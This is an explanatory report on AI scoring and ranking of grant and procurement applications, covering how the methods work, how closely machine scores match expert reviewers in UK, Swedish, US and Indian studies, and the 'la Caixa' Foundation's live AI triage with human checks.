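# AI Scoring and Ranking in Public Grant and Procurement Review

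## What is AI screening, and how does it produce a ranking?

AI screening means using software that learns from data, or a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT), to sort applications for public money before or while people review them. These include research proposals, companies' requests for innovation grants, and bids for public contracts. Typically, the software scores each application, on one criterion or overall. The funder then orders the applications by score to produce a ranking and can set a cutoff.

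According to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from the organisation behind the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, though several use it for administrative jobs such as matching applications with assessors.

### From submission to award

At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's funding of academic research, staff first check that the applicant and the paperwork qualify. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. UKRI asks academics for reviews, usually between two and six per proposal, and each reviewer gives a whole-number score from 1 to 6. Proposals with low averages go no further. The rest go to a panel, whose members each handle many applications in the call. They look at the reviewers' scores and comments and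 give each application a "prescore" from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Some panels then drop more of the low scorers without discussing them. At the meeting, the panel agrees a final score for each remaining application and ranks them, without knowing how many the budget will cover. The budget determines the cut-off, the place in the ranking below which applications get nothing, and the funder makes its formal decision based on that cut-off.

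Triage is an early sorting step that decides which applications go on to full review. At UKRI, experts read every eligible proposal before any are rejected on merit. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has added software before the expert review in its health research programme. The software flags proposals with little chance of success, and a person confirms or overturns each rejection. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 200 remote reviewers then score proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 proposals reach face-to-face interviews.

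The human reviewers in that process do not produce a stable order either. In the foundation's 2020 round, shortlisted projects moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between remote review and interview. Some of that movement presumably reflects useful information from the interviews, but it means there is no "true" ranking for a machine to match.

An early rejection can also affect later applications. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researcher-led projects across the EU, bars some low-graded applicants from its next round. According to its *Webinar on ERC Work Programme 2026*, a B at the first step of a 2025 call made a researcher ineligible in 2026.

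Innovation grants for companies work in much the same way. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) describes the process at Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, where the questions, criteria, scores and guidance changed little from the early 2000s until a recent redesign. Public contracts differ more. The buyer publishes its award criteria, usually including price, and their weights in advance. There is often a single winner, so a bidder typically has to come first rather than just score above a cut-off, as a grant applicant does.

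### Three layers of judgement

*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, a June 2026 article by the research and innovation policy consultancy Technopolis Group, divides these steps into layers. The bottom layer is formal eligibility, which covers deadlines, mandatory forms, tax compliance and the company's location. Rules can settle most of this. The next layer, which the article calls interpretative compliance, covers whether the costs are reasonable, whether the work plan is coherent, whether the project fits the objectives of the call, and whether another fund is already paying for it. These questions require context, but they aren't yet about whether the project is good.

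The top layer is merit, which includes novelty, additionality (roughly, what wouldn't happen without the grant), regional effects, and how the project compares with its rivals. Technopolis argues that merit results from applying one policy's criteria to one project, and is not a property of the text that a model could detect. The same proposal could therefore deserve money from a regional development fund but not from a fund for breakthrough technology.

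What matters most in the article, though, is how close the software's output comes to the decision itself. Technopolis separates AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. A summary informs, and so does a note that two budget tables disagree, since the reviewer can look and conclude otherwise. Scoring, ranking and excluding applicants come much closer to determining, and Technopolis would limit or prohibit them in public innovation funding for now. (This is a policy position based on other people's cases, and Technopolis did not test a system of its own.)

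The same ranked list can inform a decision or determine it. Suppose software ranks 300 applications. The list informs reviewers if they read all 300 before consulting it, but it determines 100 outcomes if the funder rejects the bottom 100 unread. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that Kristiina Tõnnisson, who heads the Estonian Research Council, described nearly the same approach as one option under discussion among European funders. AI would rank the applications, and experts would never review the bottom third. An official's sign-off on the whole batch would not amount to meaningful human review, which requires a person with the time, information and authority to reach a different result from the machine.

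### How software makes the list

There are three main methods, and they need different inputs. The resulting numbers look alike and mean different things.

AI screening can use a classifier, a program that learns to assign items to categories from examples people have already labelled. The funder collects applications from earlier rounds and their outcomes. It converts each text into numbers, which can be as simple as word counts, and fits a formula that separates successful from unsuccessful applications as well as possible. The formula gives each new application a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and sorting by score produces the ranking.

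If the formula is well calibrated, a value of 0.08 means that about 8 in 100 applications with similar text succeeded under the earlier panels. The value is a forecast of what those panels would have decided, not a measure of quality. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite a concern that close agreement with past reviews may show only that the software has reproduced the reviewers' biases. Technopolis Group adds that a system calibrated on old decisions may keep favouring the kinds of project that earlier calls funded, even after the policy has changed.

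A more mundane difficulty is that winners are rare. The "la Caixa" programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year and has funded around 5% of them. Five rounds would supply about 3,000 examples, perhaps 150 of them funded.

**A language model can score applications against written criteria**, without needing past decisions. Thelwall and colleagues gave a model the official assessment criteria, UKRI's descriptions of the six grades from "poor" to "exceptional", and the text of two sections of each application. They prompted it to write an assessment and then give a score, with fractions allowed. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model that can run offline, which mattered because UKRI kept the proposals inside a closed computing environment.

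A language model generates its output partly by chance, so the same application can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used five slightly different wordings of the request, each with a short and a long version of the instructions, and averaged the ten scores. An average can show smaller differences than a single score. For example, four 4s and one 5 average 4.2, which suggests that the application is slightly better than a plain 4. Varying the wording helps because it produces a wider spread of answers to average.

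The model's scores cluster higher and much more tightly than human reviewers' scores, so they shouldn't be read as grades on UKRI's scale. In one engineering call with 524 proposals, human reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged scores had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets were roughly bell-shaped, a pass mark of 4 would reject about a third of the proposals using the human scores and about one in a hundred using the model's. Thelwall and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank proposals. A score of 4.7 means very little to a funder unless it is compared with other scores from the same model and prompts.

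A language model can screen proposals without scoring them. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with a simpler method based on keyword lists that people had drawn up. The model sorted 959 proposals to an Indian national programme into "in" and "out", according to whether their objectives fitted the call. This doesn't rank the proposals, so a funder that later wants to be more lenient can't lower a cut-off as it could with a ranked list. It has to write new instructions and run the sort again.

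In **pairwise comparison**, the software decides which of two applications is better, repeats this over many pairs, and computes a ranking from the wins and losses, instead of grading each application separately. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to requests for time on neutron instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Each proposal there gets at most three human reviewers, and each reviewer gets at most nine proposals. Two proposals may therefore have no reviewer in common, and one reviewer's "good" may be another's "very good". Having the software compare every pair of proposals removes that problem.

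Comparing every pair of proposals also takes a lot of work. N proposals make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 40 proposals need 780 comparisons and 90 need 4,005, which is more than any panel would do. Ding and colleagues had a language model make the comparisons, at an estimated cost of about half a US cent per pair. Their prompt told the model to summarize both proposals, compare them, give reasons, and only then choose A, B or a tie.

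To turn verdicts into an order they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs. It assigns each proposal i a strength s_i, such that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The computation starts with all strengths equal and adjusts them until they fit the recorded wins as well as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It also rescales the strengths so that they add up to 1. A proposal with strength 0.06 should beat one with 0.02 three times out of four. The strengths are relative to the pool. Adding ten strong proposals lowers the existing strengths even though the old texts haven't changed, and one proposal still ranks first when every proposal in the call is poor.

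### From scores to ranks

In an invented example, five applications compete for three grants. A language model has scored each application on the 1–6 scale, averaging ten runs, and a human panel has separately scored each one from 0 to 10.

| Application | Machine score | Machine rank | Panel score | Panel rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.40 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| B | 4.95 | 2 | 7.4 | 4 |
| C | 4.82 | 3 | 8.2 | 3 |
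| D | 4.80 | 4 | 8.6 | 2 |
| E | 3.10 | 5 | 4.0 | 5 |

In the machine ranking, C is one place above D and D is one place above E, but C leads D by only 0.02 points, while D leads E by 1.70. Someone who receives only the ranks can't see this difference, which matters here because the cut-off falls between C and D. If one of C's ten runs had scored half a point lower, C's average would be 4.77 and D would get the grant. C and D are therefore borderline cases, meaning that a small change in scores would reverse the outcome. The total also doesn't show how marks vary across criteria. D's 4.80 could come from similar marks on every criterion, or from high marks for novelty and low marks for method. The second pattern would make D a mixed case.

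Ranks are useful for comparing lists made on different scales. Rank correlation measures how similarly two rankings order the same applications, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each application's two ranks and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)). In the example, the ranks of B and D each differ by two places and the others match, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. One of the three grants still goes to a different applicant, even though 0.6 may sound like decent agreement.

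If the funder had used the machine list for triage and rejected the bottom two before any expert read them, E would have lost anyway, but D would have been a false rejection, meaning an application that full review would have funded. Recall, the share of fundable applications that a screening step lets through, would have been two out of three. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that recall should be the main test for an early screening step because the two kinds of error have such different consequences. A weak application that gets through takes up some of the reviewers' time and is rejected later, but a good one that is screened out never returns to the process. The argument seems right for triage, but recall can't be the only test, because a screen that lets every application through has perfect recall without reducing the reviewers' work.

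### Why funders turned to it

The main reason for AI screening is the volume of applications. James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), and Geraint Rees of University College London gathered application numbers from 12 funders in six countries. According to the summary in RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about a third between 2024 and 2025. Increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

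The ERC's call for Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers, closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 applications. That was 60.4% more than a year before, after rises of 22% and 13% in the two preceding calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. About one applicant in 20 can expect a grant. In the UK, Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI grew by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. Together, these changes would cut an applicant's chances to little more than a quarter of their earlier level.

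These figures are counts, but the claim that generative AI caused the growth is an inference, and RoRI presents it as one. Wilsdon's argument rests mostly on timing, since the sharp increases begin soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. There is also an obvious mechanism, because a plausible proposal now takes far less time to write. He and Rees accept that some of the changes could have other explanations. Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu and former ERC panel member, told ERR News that she too thinks AI is a major factor. She put the share of AI-generated text at 60%, because the material was dull, poor and short of original ideas. Her experience as an evaluator gives that estimate some weight, but people also wrote dull proposals before 2022.

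The ERC's 60% figure is weak evidence for the AI explanation because the ERC changed its eligibility rules for the same call. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their doctorate. The window is now twice as long, running from graduation to ten years afterwards.

Measured growth also depends on the starting year. The Starting Grant call that closed in October 2022 drew only 2,696 applications, 8% fewer than the previous call, according to ERC data published by the European Office of Cyprus. The same office's *Starting Grants Application* (2021) records 4,056 applications for the April 2021 call, a 24% rise well before ChatGPT existed. The European Research Council's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports 4,807 for October 2025, which is 78% above the 2022 figure but only 19% above the 2021 one. RoRI's 57% also starts from 2022, and it is unclear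 how much that inflates the figure.

Growth has also been uneven. The ERC's Consolidator Grants, for mid-career researchers, drew 2% fewer applications in January 2026 than a year earlier, even though these applicants had the same writing tools as everyone else. AI still seems likely to have contributed to the growth, given how many funders report increases at once, but application counts can't show how much.

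Whatever the cause, evaluators have more applications to read. Technopolis Group describes evaluators as scarce and their time as a rising cost. The European Research Council's *Applying for an ERC grant in the 2027 competitions* explains that the ERC has moved the opening of one 2027 call to February to protect the quality of evaluation under the heavier workload. The Estonian Research Council uses three evaluators per project, and at that rate the latest Starting Grant call would need 23,130 reviews, up from 14,421 the year before. Tõnnisson says funders are also discussing fewer reviews per application, dropping the final interviews, and a partial lottery. In a partial lottery, evaluators pick out the strongest applications and a random draw decides among those they can't reliably tell apart.

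## How closely do machine scores match expert judgement?

Reviewers often score the same grant application quite differently, which limits how closely even very good software could match their rankings.

### How far reviewers agree with each other

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

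Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between different panels.

A good objection to the NIH result is that all the applications were strong. *When zero may not be zero* uses real submissions of every quality to show that reviewer agreement will often come out at zero when a study includes only the best ones. If the applications hardly differ, most of the variation in scores comes from the reviewers. But agreement was still low in another experiment with a wider range, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them funded and half not.

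The largest set of figures is also the newest. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k reviews is

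R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one review. The four funders used between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application on average, which gave their average scores a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good", would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

Ding and colleagues argued for pairwise comparison by machine partly because it removes the difference between harsh and lenient reviewers. This would help very little in the Norwegian data, where Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits. Adjusting every reviewer's scores to a common standard would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers judge particular applications. Better-matched experts may not help either, since reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed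 about 15% more than the average.

Disagreement of this size changes who gets money. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded 620 projects in its 2009 round. Given the random variation in panel members' scores, 59% of those projects would sometimes have missed out. Of all the proposals in that round, 9% would always have been funded, 61% never, and 29% sometimes.

That 61% is encouraging for triage, and there is some evidence that reviewers agree more readily on what not to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications and only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Their scores differed more on the poorer applications, but nearly all of those scores were too low for the difference to matter.

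Some funders report high agreement between reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found it among experts assessing proposals to the EU's researcher mobility scheme, even before they discussed them. This may be partly because most of the proposals were good and got high scores. Scores that are close together look like agreement but are not much use for ranking. The Norwegian foundation Dam had both the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability of the four funders, because its scores covered a narrow range.

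### The British test

Thelwall and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of language-model and expert scores for general research grants. It covered 2,267 applications from four calls in 2023, two from UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from its Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Each call was open to any topic in its council's field.

The researchers tested six models that a funder can download and run offline. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The others were DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, "reasoning" models that generate intermediate working before an answer. For each call, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a model's averaged scores and the experts' scores.

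Gemma 3 27B did best, but it agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other. Its correlation with single reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one human reviewer and another. Its ten-run average had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score, but this isn't comparable with the 0.24 because an average of several reviewers is easier to match, as some of their individual quirks cancel out.

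The same comparison can be made in the other direction, by estimating how well one more human reviewer would match the average. If any two reviewers correlate at r, a fourth reviewer should correlate with the average of the other three at

r / √((1 + 2r)/3)

With r = 0.24, this gives 0.34. As a check, putting the model's own correlation with single reviewers (0.186 before rounding) in the numerator gives 0.26, which is what Thelwall and colleagues observed. So the fair comparison is either 0.19 against 0.24 or 0.26 against roughly 0.34. The model is worse than a human reviewer in both comparisons, but not hugely.

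The gap is much larger for the panel stage, as these correlations for Gemma 3 27B show:

| Call | Proposals | Two reviewers | Machine and one reviewer | Two panellists | Machine and one panellist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
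| Mean | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The panel comparison probably puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because some of the panellists' agreement presumably comes from having read the same reviews, which the model did not see. Still, a machine score meant to stand in for a panellist's has to be compared with what panellists actually do, and the model's 0.14 is far below the panellists' 0.38.

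Thelwall and colleagues also used the reviewer correlations to estimate how often Gemma's scores would identify the better of two proposals. If the average reviewer score is correct, Gemma's scores would do so between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a bell-curve approximation, the hypothetical fourth reviewer would be right about 62% of the time.

These results may understate what the model could do. UKRI supplied only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application, while the human reviewers also judged the team, costs, data plans and ethics. The model's instructions still listed those criteria, so it had to score four of the six with little or no relevant information.

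### Tests in Sweden, the United States and India

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 round, which are available because Swedish law makes official documents public. They scanned the paper applications, removed personal details and translated those written in Swedish into English. Six models then scored each proposal five times, from 0 to 4, on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

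The mean correlation with the expert scores was 0.22, and the best result was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B. In the 26 cases where two panels had scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.81. Single reviewers would probably agree less than panels do.

What's odd about the 0.33 is that Gemma had read only titles and summaries. When it read the full proposals the correlation fell to 0.24. The sample is too small to show that full texts make things worse, and for Qwen 3 they made no difference. But a reviewer who judged the methods properly would surely benefit from seeing them. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are pattern-based guesses and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. (Tests with deliberately damaged proposals, which a later section covers, examine this more directly.)

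The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts, at 0.34 against 0.22. A funder that replaced three reviewers with three different models would get more consistent scores, but some of that consistency would come from shared mistakes. Averaging scores across models seemed to improve the match with experts slightly.

The highest correlations come from the neutron facility at Oak Ridge, where Ding and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, to rank proposals for three instruments over 20 rounds by comparing them in pairs. The correlation with the human ranking was typically around 0.6 but varied between 0.2 and 0.8. Some of that range is noise from small rounds. If the true correlation were 0.6, a round of 40 proposals would usually give a measured correlation between about 0.35 and 0.77.

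Agreement was much higher than in Britain, perhaps because these proposals were easier to judge. They were two pages long, the model read all of the text, and everyone was asking for time on the same instrument. The model and the method were also different. It's hard to say which of these differences mattered, especially as Ding and colleagues don't report how well the facility's reviewers agreed with each other. If the reviewers' agreement was also about 0.6, the model did as well as a person, but if it was 0.9, the model did badly.

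Two choices in the analysis also favour the machine. Where proposals tied on the machine's score, the researchers used the human score to break the tie, which makes the two rankings more similar. They also report that every correlation reaches at least 0.5 once they remove the 10% of proposals on which human and machine disagreed most, but removing disagreements always raises a correlation. Identifying those proposals is a sensible way to find cases for a committee to look at again, but a funder that relied on the ranking couldn't leave them out.

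The Indian comparison by Nagarajappa and colleagues covered only whether proposals fit the call. The screening committee had sent 323 of the 959 proposals to peer review. The keyword method kept 255 of those, a recall of 79%, while the language model kept 148, a recall of 46%.

Part of the difference arises because the language model let through only 244 proposals, while the keyword method let through 370. Even a perfect selection of 244 would have had a recall of only 76%. Random selections of the same sizes would have had recalls of 25% and 39%, so both methods did better than chance. The keyword method still did better, since 69% of the proposals it let through matched the committee's choices, compared with 61% for the language model.

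This result shows that a newer technique can perform worse than a simple one, and that a screen can classify 72% of proposals correctly and still reject more than half of the ones the committee wanted. It doesn't show how well language models perform in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues say they weren't trying to benchmark particular models, and they don't name the one they used. They also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and the keyword method had the advantage of lists tailored to this programme.

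### Would newer models do better?

None of these results measures what the strongest current systems can do, because by late 2026 every model the studies name was either fairly small or at least a generation old. The Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models were small or medium-sized, and a funder could run them on its own equipment. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a larger commercial service, but Google had since replaced it with newer versions.

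Size clearly matters up to a point, since the 1-billion-parameter Gemma did much worse than the 27-billion-parameter version in the British test. Beyond that, the evidence is weaker. The two reasoning models were slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B but did worse on reviewer scores, though Thelwall and colleagues ran them with only one of the two sets of instructions. In Sweden, the larger version of DeepSeek R1 did better than the smaller one on full texts (0.21 against 0.12) and about the same on summaries.

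A more capable model might find a flaw in a method that Gemma 3 would miss, but its correlation with reviewers might not rise, because the reviewers might have missed the flaw too. With three reviewers who correlate at 0.24, the average score has a reliability of about 0.49, so even a model that predicted the reviewers' shared view perfectly would correlate with that average at only about 0.70 (the square root of the reliability). The British result of 0.26 is well below that maximum, so it doesn't establish a limit on AI screening. It also doesn't show that a newer model has closed the gap. UKRI's retrospective trial, covered in a later section, is one way to find out.

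### From a correlation to a cut-off

A funder needs a short calculation to get from a correlation of 0.26 to the number of good applications a cut-off would lose. The calculation here assumes that the funder cares most about the applications reviewers would put in their top tenth, and that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve. Each set is measured in standard deviations from its own mean.

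1. Convert the rank correlation into an ordinary one: r = 2 sin(π × 0.26 / 6) ≈ 0.271.
2. On a bell curve, the top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and its average member is at 1.755.
3. An application at 1.755 on the reviewers' scale has an expected machine score of 0.271 × 1.755 ≈ 0.48. Actual machine scores vary around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.271²) ≈ 0.96.
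4. To land in the machine's bottom half, the application has to score below 0, which is 0.48/0.96 = 0.5 of these standard deviations under its expected score. About 31% of a bell curve lies below that point.
5. To land in the machine's bottom tenth, it has to score below −1.28. That is (1.28 + 0.48)/0.96 ≈ 1.83 standard deviations under its expected score, and about 3.4% of the curve lies below that.

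Repeating the calculation for the whole top tenth, instead of its average member, still gives 31% for the bottom half and raises the other figure to 3.5%. Each figure in the table is the share of the reviewers' top tenth that the cut would reject. The table also includes the hypothetical extra human reviewer described earlier, whose correlation with the average of three colleagues was about 0.34.

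| Cut | Random | Machine ranking | One extra human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 31% | 25% |
| Bottom third | 33% | 17% | 13% |
| Bottom tenth | 10% | 3.5% | 2% |

In a call with 700 applications, 70 are in the reviewers' top tenth. Rejecting the machine's bottom half would lose about 22 of them, which is better than the 35 lost by a random cut but still seems unacceptable. Letting a single human reviewer reject half the applications would also be a bad idea, since it would lose about 18. Rejecting only the machine's bottom tenth would lose two or three. European funders have reportedly discussed rejecting the bottom third without expert review, which would lose about 12 with a ranking of this quality.

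The calculation is rough because reviewer scores cluster around certain values and the correlation may vary along the scale. If machines, like people, are better at spotting weak applications than at ordering strong ones, a small cut would do less damage than the table suggests. Thelwall and colleagues don't report whether accuracy differs in this way, and a single correlation can't show it.

### Working backwards from recall

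A funder can also choose the recall it wants and work out how many applications it can reject. By the same approximation, a funder using a ranking with a correlation of 0.26 could reject about 13% of applications and keep 95% of the reviewers' top tenth. To keep 99%, it could reject only about 4%, which may not save enough of the reviewers' time to cover the cost of running and checking the system.

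The share of applications a funder can safely reject using machine scores depends heavily on how well those scores correlate with expert judgement. At a correlation of 0.6, the typical figure at Oak Ridge, a funder could reject about 40% of applications and still keep 95% of the top tenth. A funder deciding whether to use AI for triage therefore needs a correlation measured on its own calls, with its own forms and reviewers. If it uses a figure from a different kind of application, its estimate of how many proposals it can safely reject could be off by a factor of three.

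Recall is also hard to measure once a screen is in use, because nobody finds out what the rejected applications would have scored. To estimate it, the funder needs experts to review a random sample of those applications in full, without knowing that the software rejected them. Measuring recall is easier before launch, because the funder can run the software on a past round in which people reviewed every application. In both cases, the result depends on how "fundable" is defined. Nagarajappa and colleagues counted the proposals that a committee sent on to peer review. That group is much larger than the group that would win a grant, and a screen could do well on one and poorly on the other.

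### Agreement is not accuracy about merit

All of these figures are calculated as if the expert scores were correct. Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals, and they use the average score because nothing better is available. A machine's score could differ from the reviewers' because either is wrong, and a match may mean only that the machine has reproduced the reviewers' biases.

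Later research results have so far given little support to either side. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites an analysis of more than 400 grant renewals at one NIH institute and another of 1,492 grants at a second. Neither found a correlation between the review score and the number of publications that followed. For grants in Hungary, *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* reports correlations of −0.12 to 0.09 between mean reviewer scores and several measures of later publication.

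These studies could follow only funded applications, the same limitation as in the NIH agreement experiment. Funded applications differ little in quality, so reviewers may be quite good at excluding poor applications even if the correlation is weak. But a weak correlation does suggest that they can't finely rank the good ones.

Ding and colleagues are unusual in testing both rankings against later publications. Their measure averages the proposals' rank positions, weighted by the number of publications each led to, so a score of 1 would mean that all the publications came from the top-ranked proposal. At one instrument, the machine ranking scored 0.481 and the human ranking 0.474. At another, they scored 0.542 and 0.514. These differences are well within the noise, and Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the machine is no worse than people at finding productive proposals. But if the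 ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a random order of the accepted proposals would score about 0.5, so neither ranking seems to have predicted publications much better than chance.

A strong correlation between scores and later results could be misleading. *Does peer review choose the best science?* gives the example of applicants from elite institutions, who may produce highly cited work whatever they propose. A system that ranked applicants by institution without reading their applications could look effective. The article therefore looks for the "value-added" of peer review, meaning what reviewers' judgement contributes beyond such information. The same test would suit a machine ranking, which might be influenced by signs of prestige in the text.

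Partial lotteries could provide better data. When a funder randomly selects winners from a group of applications, neither human nor machine scores affect the selection, and researchers can later compare both sets of scores with what the winners produced. A lottery among applications of similar quality would still cover only a narrow range, so a funder would learn more about triage by also funding a few applications the machine had ranked low. Publications and citations would remain an imperfect test, since a sound project can fail for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen.

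## What happened when funders let AI reject applications?

The tests described so far used past rounds, so no applicant lost a grant because of them. Two funders have let AI screening reject live applications. The "la Caixa" Foundation has done so since 2023, with two people checking each rejection. CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers that distributes public money, used AI in 2026 to reject half the proposals in a call before anyone had read them. After protests, it promised to repeat the review.

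### How the "la Caixa" software flags a proposal

The foundation's programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, with three-year grants of up to €1 million. The main account of its software comes from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who are candid about its faults but aren't independent, because they work for the foundation and for the companies that supply the system.

The developers train the software on the full text of proposals from earlier rounds of the same programme. They remove personal and organisational details and sort the proposals into three classes by peer-review score. For the 2023 round, the bottom class was everything below 5.54 on the foundation's scale of 1 to 8, and the top class was everything above 6.19. The developers then train three models to predict a proposal's class from its text. The software flags a new proposal only if all three models put it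 in the bottom class. The developers plan to retrain the models every year, and the thresholds can shift slightly each time.

The system uses BioLinkBERT, BioELECTRA and a second version of BioLinkBERT with an adapter, a small trainable add-on. Science|Business calls it generative AI, which is a little misleading because the models are classifiers and don't generate text. They use a much richer representation of the text than word counts, though.

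Requiring all three models to agree reduces the number of proposals at risk of rejection. In the 2022 trial, at least one model put 216 proposals in the bottom class, at least two put 160 there, and all three put 116 there. But two of the models share the same base, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models.

When the foundation's evaluators asked what criteria the models apply, they learned that there are none. The models only detect statistical similarities between a new proposal and earlier ones. To help evaluators interpret a prediction, the developers run each proposal again one section at a time, and then with one section missing. A chart shows how each section affects the predicted chance that the proposal falls in the bottom class. In one published example, the proposal's result improved when the developers left out the section on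 ethical and social issues. The chart can show which section to look at, but not what is wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider this lack of explanation the system's major technical limitation.

### The 2022 trial

In 2022 the foundation ran the software without letting it affect any decision. All 546 eligible proposals still went to peer review, so the foundation could later check what happened to the ones the software had flagged.

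Two human readers also reviewed the flagged proposals. The foundation chose people who had served on the programme's selection committees and knew what kinds of project it usually funds. If either reader has a reasonable doubt about a flag, the proposal goes on to peer review. Under that rule, the readers would have reinstated 30 of the 116 flagged proposals and rejected the other 86.

The flags clearly carried some information. About 80 proposals reach the interviews in a typical round, so 116 picked at random would have included about 17 of them, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one.

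That one proposal won a grant, although both readers had confirmed its removal. The remote reviewers had been divided about it, partly because its expected impact seemed too local. The readers also made a similar mistake with a proposal the software had not flagged. The foundation had mixed 13 unflagged proposals into their pile and told them that some were unflagged. They voted to discard one, and it too won a grant.

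In both cases, the project looked very different from those that normally succeed in the programme. This suggests a weakness in the design, because the readers know the programme's history and the models learned from it, so both are likely to miss the same unusual projects. A second check helps most when the reader and the model make different mistakes.

If the 2022 round funded about 30 proposals, as later rounds did, losing one of them means a recall of about 97%. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would have lost four or five of them. The difference is encouraging, but one loss in one round is very little evidence, since the long-run average could be anywhere from almost no losses to about five per round. The interview figures are stronger evidence that the software does better than chance.

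### Live use and the readers' reinstatements

The foundation began using the system in 2023. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which excerpts a report in *Nature*, gives the figures for the 2025 round.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Reinstated | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 16% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 13% |
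| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 11% |

In 2025, specialists peer-reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, more than the total number eligible in 2022, and the foundation funded 34. The software spared reviewers some work, but growth in applications added more.

The readers reinstated 46 proposals, or 38% of those the software flagged, up from 26% in the trial, so they were not simply approving whatever it proposed. Each reader may have disagreed with the software less often than that, because one doubtful reader is enough to reinstate a proposal. If their doubts were independent, each reader doubted about 21% of the flags, because 1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38.

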